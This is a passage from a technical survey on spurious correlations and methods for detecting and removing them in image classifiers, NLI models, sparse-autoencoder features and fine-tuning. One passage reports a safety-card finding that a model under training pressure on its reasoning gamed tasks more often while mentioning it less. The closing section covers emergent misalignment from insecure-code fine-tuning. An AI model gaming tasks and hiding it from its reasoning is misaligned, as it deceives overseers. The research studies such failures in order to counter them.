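*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen. The gradient describes only very small changes around each training image. Suppose x is 0 without a patch and 1 with one, and the patch contributes 3x² − 2x³ to the score for "benign". The slope is 6x − 6x², which is zero at both 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore zero on every training image, yet adding a patch still raises the score by 1. Heo and colleagues also trained a small network on two-dimensional data and found that its gradient along the irrelevant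 dimension was close to zero at all the training points, but its answers still depended on that dimension. A strong penalty on the weights, which makes the network's output smoother, solved the problem, but too much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

They propose changing the marked pixels during training and requiring the correct answer anyway:

minimise over θ: ℓ(x) + α · max ℓ(x + ε·m), with every change |ε| ≤ κ

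Here ℓ is the loss, m is the mask and κ limits how far each pixel may change. This method trains the network's behaviour instead of its explanation, but the most harmful change becomes hard to find when the mask is large. In a simple linear model with random changes, D marked features match the target exactly, while the core feature has noise with variance 1/K. The weight on the core feature is then K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight falls from 0.5 for 10 marked features to 0.1 for 90. Heo and colleagues therefore combine the changes with the gradient penalty and report error rates 20% to 90% lower than the best earlier method's.

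An incomplete mask creates another loophole. Suppose a pixel x₁ inside the mask always has the same value as a pixel x₂ at the edge of the patch, just outside the mask. A network that switches from using x₁ to using x₂ gives the same outputs on every image, but its gradient inside the mask drops to zero.

Researchers have produced such changes on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned standard image networks with the heatmap as part of the loss. The heatmaps, including those from layer-wise relevance propagation, changed radically, but accuracy barely fell. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a developer can make a network produce any chosen heatmaps without changing any of its class probabilities on the data.

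These experiments prove that a heatmap can fail to match a network's behaviour, but not that this happens when a developer is honestly trying to remove a shortcut. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) comes closer to that situation, testing several ways of training networks to ignore everything outside a region that an expert had marked. The methods improved accuracy on data that differed from the training set, but the networks whose heatmaps moved most towards the marked region were not reliably the ones that improved. Training with masks can therefore help, but a corrected heatmap is weak evidence that it has. A developer who has trained against one test needs a different one to check the result, such as adding the patch to new images.

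The same problem can affect a language model's written reasoning. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. Here, a "shortcut" is a way of gaming a task, not a cue in the input. During the run, signs of such gaming in the model's solutions became 26% more common. Terms related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

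## Text classifiers that count negations: from a correlation in the data to proof that the model uses it

A developer can mark a coloured patch in a photograph and train a model to ignore it. This does not work for a word such as "not", because the meaning of a sentence depends on the word. A text classifier has to use it without treating it as proof of a particular answer.

Natural language inference is the usual test case. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). MNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs.

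### Negation and shared words

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces some of the correlations in MNLI to how people wrote the dataset. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it, so words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" became strongly associated with the contradiction label. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 53.9% of MNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

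Shared words are another cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The hypothesis followed from the premise in 2,158 of these pairs and not in 261.

These counts don't show whether a model trained on the data uses the cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, collected examples that a simple model could solve without properly reading the context. They rewrote the context of 600 examples to change the correct label, but left the sentence that had given away the answer unchanged. A model that relied only on that sentence would keep its old answer and get every example wrong. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got about 74% right. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with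 Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and reports that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

### HANS: a test on which the shared-word rule fails

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to find out whether models rely on words shared by the premise and the hypothesis. It has 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from 30 templates. All the words of each hypothesis appear in its premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. The test covers three versions of this shortcut.

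| A model might assume that a premise implies | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of its words | The judge called the lawyer. | The lawyer called the judge. |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model from 2018, were almost always right on HANS when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but mostly scored below 10% when it did not. BERT got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong. Crowd workers were only 76% accurate on HANS, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain why the models' errors were so one-sided.

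Most of the models did very well on HANS after training on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs, so the original training data were probably a large part of the problem. The added pairs could also teach a new shortcut. In one experiment, they included many passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis and none that did. BERT then misclassified every pair in which a passive premise did entail the hypothesis.

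HANS may overstate how much models rely on shared words. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared BERT's accuracy on HANS with its accuracy on MNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. When the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, BERT was right on 12.9% of the HANS pairs but 82.5% of the MNLI pairs. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a low score partly reflects unfamiliar grammar.

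Joshi and colleagues also distinguish two properties of a cue. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the cue changed. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would give that example the label associated with the cue. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. Negation is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient. Deleting "not" from "The differential will not grow" may change the correct label, and a good model should then change its answer too. A fair test for a shortcut must therefore remove the word without changing the relation between the two sentences.

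### Following negation through UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated procedure that proposes cues, tests whether a model uses them, and then tries to reduce that use. The procedure was applied to BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on MNLI three times from different random starts. One cue that passed every stage was the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis.

**Proposing a rule.** The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five superficial patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The negation rule is true if the hypothesis contains one of 21 words, including "not", "never" and "don't". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects the code if it doesn't. These checks and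 the removal of near-duplicates left 172 of the 625 candidates.

**Filtering by statistics.** The procedure then measures how strongly each rule is associated with each label. The reported figures for negation correspond to these counts in a sample of 3,000 pairs:

| | Negation in the hypothesis | No negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 316 | 684 |
| Other labels | 278 | 1,722 |

The odds of a contradiction are 316/278 with a negation and 684/1,722 without one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.86. Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 comparisons, and about 26 of them would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no rule were associated with any label. The procedure therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires the association to reappear in a held-out 30% of the pairs. It then ranks the rules by a mix of odds ratio, precision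 and coverage, and keeps the top ten.

The next step checks the model on pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. If the model wrongly answers "contradiction" more often on these than on pairs without a negation, the cue is kept. All ten cues passed for both models. This is weak evidence, because pairs with a negation may be harder for some other reason.

**Editing the text.** GPT-4o rewrites each pair so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the rule is false, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer. For each accepted edit, the procedure computes

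Δp = p(contradiction | edited pair) − p(contradiction | original pair).

In one pair, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis contradicts this on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis is that the temples cannot take that form because the style is unknown. It still contradicts the premise, so a model that relies on meaning should give the same answer for both versions.

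A model counts as using a cue if removing the cue lowers the label's probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Removing the negation words from 421 pairs lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by an average of 7.9 points. The drop was also significant for RoBERTa.

The temple example also shows a limitation of the test. "Cannot" is not among the 21 words, so the rule is false for the edited sentence even though the sentence still contains a negation. A model that responds to any form of negation might hardly change its answer, and the test would then understate the model's reliance on the cue.

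Finally, the confirmed rule divides the training data into six groups, according to whether each example contains a negation and which of the three labels it has. Nobody has to assign examples to groups by hand.

### Ten cues and two models

The table lists all ten cues. The drop is the average fall in BERT's probability for the associated label, in percentage points.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Drop | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
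|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
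| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "All", "never" or similar in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
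| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but this cue is a poor example. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by about as much as removing negation did. The cue failed the test because only 27 edited pairs were available (p = 0.113), too few to detect an effect of that size more than about a third of the time. The odds ratio is also unreliable, because the cue's coverage and precision imply that the ratio comes from about six pairs in the held-back data, five of them contradictions. These results leave open whether either model uses the cue.

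For the cue that combines a word such as "there" or "is" with "no" or "none", BERT's probability of contradiction fell significantly across 78 edited pairs (p = 0.0025), while RoBERTa's hardly changed on the same pairs (p = 0.91). Both models had the same training data, so nobody could have predicted this difference by inspecting MNLI.

Film reviews also contained strong correlations that BERT did not appear to use. The procedure found ten rules in each of two review collections, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" or "stupid". Their average odds ratio was about 5, higher than that of negation in MNLI. Thirteen of the 20 rules had enough examples for the editing test, and BERT used none of them by the test's criterion. The average change was 0.26 points in one collection and 0.67 in the other, from one training run each. The test does not show that BERT ignores the word "excellent",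 because the edited review still expresses its praise in other words, and BERT could evidently recognise the sentiment without the listed words.

### How clean the edits were

The verdicts depend on whether the edits preserve the label. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that 45 preserved it. The other five had softened the original, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". Such errors could matter for the smaller effects. If a tenth of the edits weaken a contradiction, and a sound model lowers the probability of contradiction by 50 points on those, the average drop is 5 points, above the threshold of 3.

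The edits to the three cues that only BERT used barely changed RoBERTa's output, so faulty edits are unlikely to explain the change in BERT's.

Many edits also remove several cues at once. In the temple example, four of the ten rules became false, and GPT-4o changed the premise as well as the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured drop as an upper limit on what the individual cue contributes. A comparison with rewrites that leave the cue in place would help separate the cue's effect from the effect of rewriting. DeGrave and colleagues made a similar comparison when they swapped random patches of X-rays to see how much any swap changed the answer.

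### Training around the cue with a product of experts

Once a cue is known, a developer can train a model in partnership with a second one that knows only the cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small bias-only model, which might see only whether a negation is present. They then freeze it and train the main model on the combined prediction

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

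where p and b are the probabilities from the main and the bias-only model. This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results so that they add up to one, which is why the method is called a product of experts. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model.

For example, suppose a hypothesis contains "not" and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. The untrained main model gives each label one third, so the combined prediction is also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus that label's combined probability. This is 0.2 if the pair is a contradiction and 0.9 if it is an entailment, whereas standard training would give 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns little from pairs that the cue already explains, and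 on the exceptions it has to learn to use evidence that outweighs the cue.

A product of experts can work well where reweighting helps little. Clark and colleagues added to each MNLI hypothesis a symbol that almost always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% for nearly every pair, so weights based on its mistakes were almost uniform. On test data with random symbols, accuracy was 68.1% with standard training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with a product of experts.

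Combining the main model with a bias-only model can also overcorrect. If other features of the input indicate when the cue is unreliable, the main model learns to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. In one such test, the main model gave the label suggested by a meaningless cue an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% expected from an unbiased model. Clark and colleagues reduced the problem by having the main model learn how much weight to give the cue in each example. On HANS, though, simple reweighting raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, more than any of their combined models did.

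Someone still has to know the cue to build the bias-only model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a weak general-purpose model, on the assumption that it will pick up the shortcuts by itself. Ravuru and Srivastava instead feed the bias-only model the true-or-false values of the rules they have confirmed.

### The best method depended on the task

They tested mitigation on HANS and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), the toxic comments more often mention identities such as Muslim or Black, so a classifier may learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. Pairing each of the eight identities with each of the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The table shows accuracy on HANS and worst-group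 accuracy on CivilComments.

| | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Comments, BERT | Comments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced groups | | | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole model fine-tuned on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |

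BERT had the largest gain on HANS, 12.58 points, with a loss of at most 1.2 points on MNLI. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so the pairs whose hypothesis does not follow are more informative. BERT still got most of these wrong, but its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5% for rearranged words, from 1.4% to 19.3% for word sequences and from 5.3% to 34.7% for clauses. The overall scores imply that its accuracy on the other half of the test, where the hypothesis does follow, fell from about 99% to 93%.

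A simpler search for cues achieved much of this gain. Ravuru and Srivastava used the ten single words most closely tied to a label in a product of experts, and BERT scored 60.5% on HANS in one training run. With the rules from UNMASK, it averaged 63.8%.

On CivilComments, refitting the last layer with the automatic groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-made labels. This 1.7-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the automatic groups did about as well as the manual ones. Six of the ten rules contain identity terms, and together they cover all eight identities except male and female.

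Another rule detects insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any cue. But insults often make a comment toxic, so they are arguably a core feature. The editing test can show that a model uses a cue, but GPT-4o made the initial judgement that the cue is irrelevant to the task. A person should review that judgement before training a model to rely less on insults.

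### Why refitting the last layer failed on MNLI

On MNLI, the last-layer repair did not improve BERT's results on HANS and lowered its accuracy on ordinary test pairs by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava also grouped the test pairs by label and by whether they contained a negation, and found that the repair lowered BERT's accuracy in the worst group from 62.1% to 37.9%.

They suggest that the shortcuts in MNLI are patterns of words and grammar spread over all three labels, which a new last layer on frozen features cannot separate. In CivilComments, the cues are concentrated in the toxic class, and the features already separate toxic from harmless comments well. The limits of retraining only the last layer plausibly explain the lack of progress on HANS. To tell "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge", the last layer needs features that show who called whom in each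 sentence and whether the two match. BERT's final features may not contain that comparison.

It does not explain the fall in worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted BERT's last layer on MNLI, using hand-labelled negation groups, and worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%. Their balanced set came from validation data and addressed one cue. Ravuru and Srivastava used training data, balanced a separate set for each cue, and then pooled the sets. A set balanced for shared words can still contain too many contradiction examples that include a negation, so the pooled set may not have been balanced for any cue.

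The fitting was also unstable. With Kirichenko and colleagues' original settings, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. The settings behind the main results were more stable, but the fitting and the choice of data may still have contributed as much to BERT's poor result as the frozen features did.

In the editing test, the repair reduced BERT's average response to removing the confirmed cues by 62%, compared with 52% for the product of experts. A smaller response is not enough to show that a repair has worked, because a model that becomes less certain about everything also responds less to edits.

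### Cues without a rule and data without a model

UNMASK can find only cues that a short piece of code can detect. A text's topic, tone or style may also predict the label, but word lists and character counts don't capture these reliably. GPT-4o also has to detect the pattern within a batch of 40 examples, so it will probably miss rare cues.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Researchers use it to evaluate reward models, which score answers and help train language models. In one part of the collection, answers longer than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the safety part, refusals to requests involving personal information were always preferred (odds ratio 161). In a third part, preferred answers more often contained the names of Hogwarts houses (odds ratio 3.6).

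The researchers did not test a reward model on these cues, so the results are only correlations in the data. Some of the cues may not be spurious, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer. To find out whether a reward model uses the cues, a tester would have to edit the answers and compare the model's scores. This doesn't require access to the model's weights. For the MNLI cues, the language models that proposed and edited them cost less than $10 for a full run.

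## Occupation from biographies: removing gender from a language model's internal features

A person can look for cues inside the model rather than in the text as UNMASK does. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) break a language model's activity down into features that people can interpret, and a person then switches off those unrelated to the task. They tested this on data in which the shortcut and the label always agree, so reweighting the data could not have helped.

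### Male professors and female nurses

The data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Marks and colleagues froze two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activity to tell professors from nurses. On the test set, the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's occupation 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. Its accuracy in the worst group was 24.4%.

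### Rewriting activity as a few features

For each token (a word or part of one), a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers x. The individual numbers, or neurons, rarely have a clear meaning. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

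x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature for this token, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. For Pythia, the dictionary has 64 times as many features as x has numbers, but most strengths are zero for any given token. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ · Σ fᵢ,

where x̂ is the sum without ε. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises the use of features. Training needs no labels, only general text, about two billion tokens of it for Pythia.

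For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the dictionary contains the direction (1, 0) for female pronouns and (0.6, 0.8) for nursing. If a token activates the pronoun feature with strength 2 and the nursing feature with strength 1, the layer's activity is (2.6, 0.8). Switching off the pronoun feature leaves (0.6, 0.8), so the nursing feature is intact. Switching off the first neuron instead leaves (0, 0.8), which removes the pronoun feature but also part of the nursing feature.

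Features are also easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of both on a scale from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most to the biography classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the neurons that mattered most.

### Switching off what a person judges irrelevant

The repair method, SHIFT, starts by finding the features that drive the classifier. Switching off a feature of strength f changes the classifier's loss m by roughly

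−f · ∂m/∂f.

If f = 2 and the derivative is −0.3, setting the feature to zero raises the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier depends on that feature. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for many features at once. Marks and colleagues improved the estimate by averaging the derivative over ten strengths between zero and f, much as DeGrave and colleagues did for their X-ray heatmaps.

This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and checked which words it made the model more likely to produce. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to occupation and set them to zero. As an optional last step,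 they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

| | Occupation: Pythia | Occupation: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
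| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The gender columns show how often the answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. With retraining, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was within three points of that of the classifier trained on balanced data for Pythia, and almost equal to it for Gemma. The retraining used the same biographies that had first produced a gender classifier. Only the features had changed, because a person had decided which ones belonged to the task and so supplied the information that the labels lacked.

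The person's choice of features was also about as good as a choice made with labels. In two rows of the table, the researchers used the balanced data to pick the features or neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Features picked this way gave lower worst-group accuracy than the person's selection for Pythia, and somewhat higher for Gemma. Neurons picked this way did much worse, as the two-neuron example would suggest.

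Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for removing cues that nobody has named in advance, but their test was not blind. They judged the features themselves, knowing they had built the dataset around gender. Someone who didn't know this might have kept some of the features they removed.

The keyword classifier is a less demanding way to use human judgement. A person names the core features instead of rejecting the spurious ones. The classifier uses only the similarity between a biography's representation and those of 20 words that the researchers chose, such as "hospital" and "dissertation". On Gemma, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% without a sparse autoencoder.

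### Deleting the pronouns

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the biographies are too easy a test. Ten of the 55 features removed from Pythia belong to the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model processes its context. Removing only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, and removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%, compared with 76.0% for removing all 55.

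An even simpler repair is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and train a new classifier. A classifier trained this way on activity from an early layer of Pythia reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. One trained on the layer that Marks and colleagues used reached only 86.5% accuracy overall.

The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test and leaves open whether SHIFT is a good method, which seems right. Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas a person inspecting features might discover it. But SHIFT would be most useful for cues that no list of words captures, such as a flattering tone, and the biographies do not test whether it works for those.

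### Spurious Correlation Removal

The experiment has since become a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Spurious Correlation Removal is part of *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of such tests. A tester trains a classifier on biased data, switches off a fixed number of features, and measures accuracy on balanced data without retraining. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the score in terms of three accuracies:

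score = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before)

Here A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means that switching off the features recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that all of it was recovered. In the table above, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. With retraining, Gemma would score 1. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier needs retraining, even though the features separate the two concepts well.

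The benchmark also doesn't use a human judge. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, the tester trains a second classifier on the spurious label, here gender, and switches off the features that contribute most to it. The standard number is ten, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The score therefore measures whether an autoencoder puts a known cue into a few removable features, not whether anyone would find an unknown one.

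In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used the benchmark to test a change to autoencoder training. Each feature has one direction for detecting a concept in the model's activity and another for writing it back. In ordinary training the two directions can come to differ, and some features never become active. Brzozowski and Chung forced the dot product of the two directions to equal 1. With dictionaries of about 65,000 features, this improved the score on Pythia-160M however many features were active at a time. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better when up to about 110 features were active per token, and the new method was better above that. They suggest that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective, but on Gemma it helped only when more features were active, which means the autoencoder was less selective.

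There is also some evidence from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected features and reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions, while it still recognised the demographics associated with names. The model could therefore still encode a characteristic while relying on it less.

### Do the features mean anything?

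All this depends on the autoencoder finding features that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activity built from 3,200 known directions, of which about 20 were active at a time. In the simplest version of the test, one common type of autoencoder reproduced 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while another type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7–9%, mostly the frequent ones. Gendered pronouns are frequent, which may be one reason SHIFT worked on the biographies, but an autoencoder could easily miss a rare cue.

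They then compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on real activity from Gemma-2-2B. In one version, the directions vᵢ were random and stayed fixed, while the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another, the directions could move, but only slightly. These are results for one type of autoencoder:

| | Fully trained | Random directions | Near-random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
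| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Identifying a concept from five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The near-random features were also almost as easy to describe in words as normally trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests does not prove that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

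The comparison is less damaging than the headline figures suggest. The best reported baseline scores are 0.69 for identifying concepts and 0.73 for changing facts, but no single baseline achieves both. "Near-random" also allows a good deal of learning. A direction may move until its cosine similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8, when it can have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. However, a stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.3, and the score for changing facts was still 0.68.

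Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Their main tests did not include Spurious Correlation Removal. Marks and colleagues found that switching off random features had no effect, but they drew those features from a trained dictionary, so this control doesn't show whether a person could do equally well by choosing features from a random dictionary. Running SHIFT on a random dictionary would test this directly.

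SHIFT raised the classifier's accuracy on female professors and male nurses, whom it had never seen in training. This improvement was measured from the classifier's behaviour, so it counts as evidence even if the labels people gave to the features are wrong.

### Reading a shortcut from the weight change

A developer who fine-tunes a model can also compare the model before and after fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to find a shortcut without labels or a human judge.

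Their main example is emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The code examples came from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, so every example reflected a malicious programmer's character as well as the coding task. Models trained on the same insecure code with an educational framing did not give the harmful answers.

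Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, a method that keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction ΔW. Any such matrix splits into a sum of simple parts, the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in a layer's input and writes one direction u to its output, with strength σ. The method, GRASP, treats the first part as the shortcut. This requires three assumptions:

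1. The shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength of the push varies.
2. The task consists of many subtopics that push in different directions with similar strength. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and exposed passwords.
3. The shortcut pushes much harder than the task, because the original model did not expect the two to occur together.

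Under these assumptions, they prove a lower limit on how well the first part matches the true shortcut directions u_S and v_S. If the shortcut has strength a and each task direction has strength s, the limit simplifies to

|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2s/a,

minus an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. A value of 1 would be a perfect match. If the shortcut is ten times as strong as a task direction, the limit is 0.8. If it is only twice as strong, the limit is 0, which is true of any directions whatever, so the guarantee says nothing.

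For two of their three experiments, they report the average ratio of the first part's strength to the second's, which was 2.3 in one and 2.8 in the other. Taken as rough estimates of a/s, these ratios give limits of only 0.13 and 0.29. The evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments, although the theorem explains why it might.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see the empty guarantee as a strength because the method then "correctly does not identify" a factor that isn't dominant. But the algorithm always returns a strongest part, even when the guarantee doesn't apply. If the task itself acts mainly along one direction, that part may represent the task. The researchers recommend checking for a clear gap after the first σ and inspecting the direction before removing it. The inspection brings back some of the human judgement, because a gap alone cannot show that the dominant direction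 is unwanted.

### Training again without the direction

After finding the directions, GRASP discards the fine-tuned model and starts again from the original. At every training step, it removes from the gradient g of each matrix the component that would rebuild the shortcut:

g ← g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ · u₁v₁ᵀ

Here ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The model keeps whatever it encoded along these directions before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning cannot add to it. GRASP is therefore a form of prevention, and it requires a second training run.

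The first experiment used a coding model with 32 billion parameters and 6,000 examples of insecure code. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model eight general questions 100 times. They counted harmful answers with and without incoherent ones. The last column shows how often the models wrote insecure code, which was the assigned task, so a high score there counts as success. The original model scored 39.9%.

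| | Harmful, coherent only | Harmful, all | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

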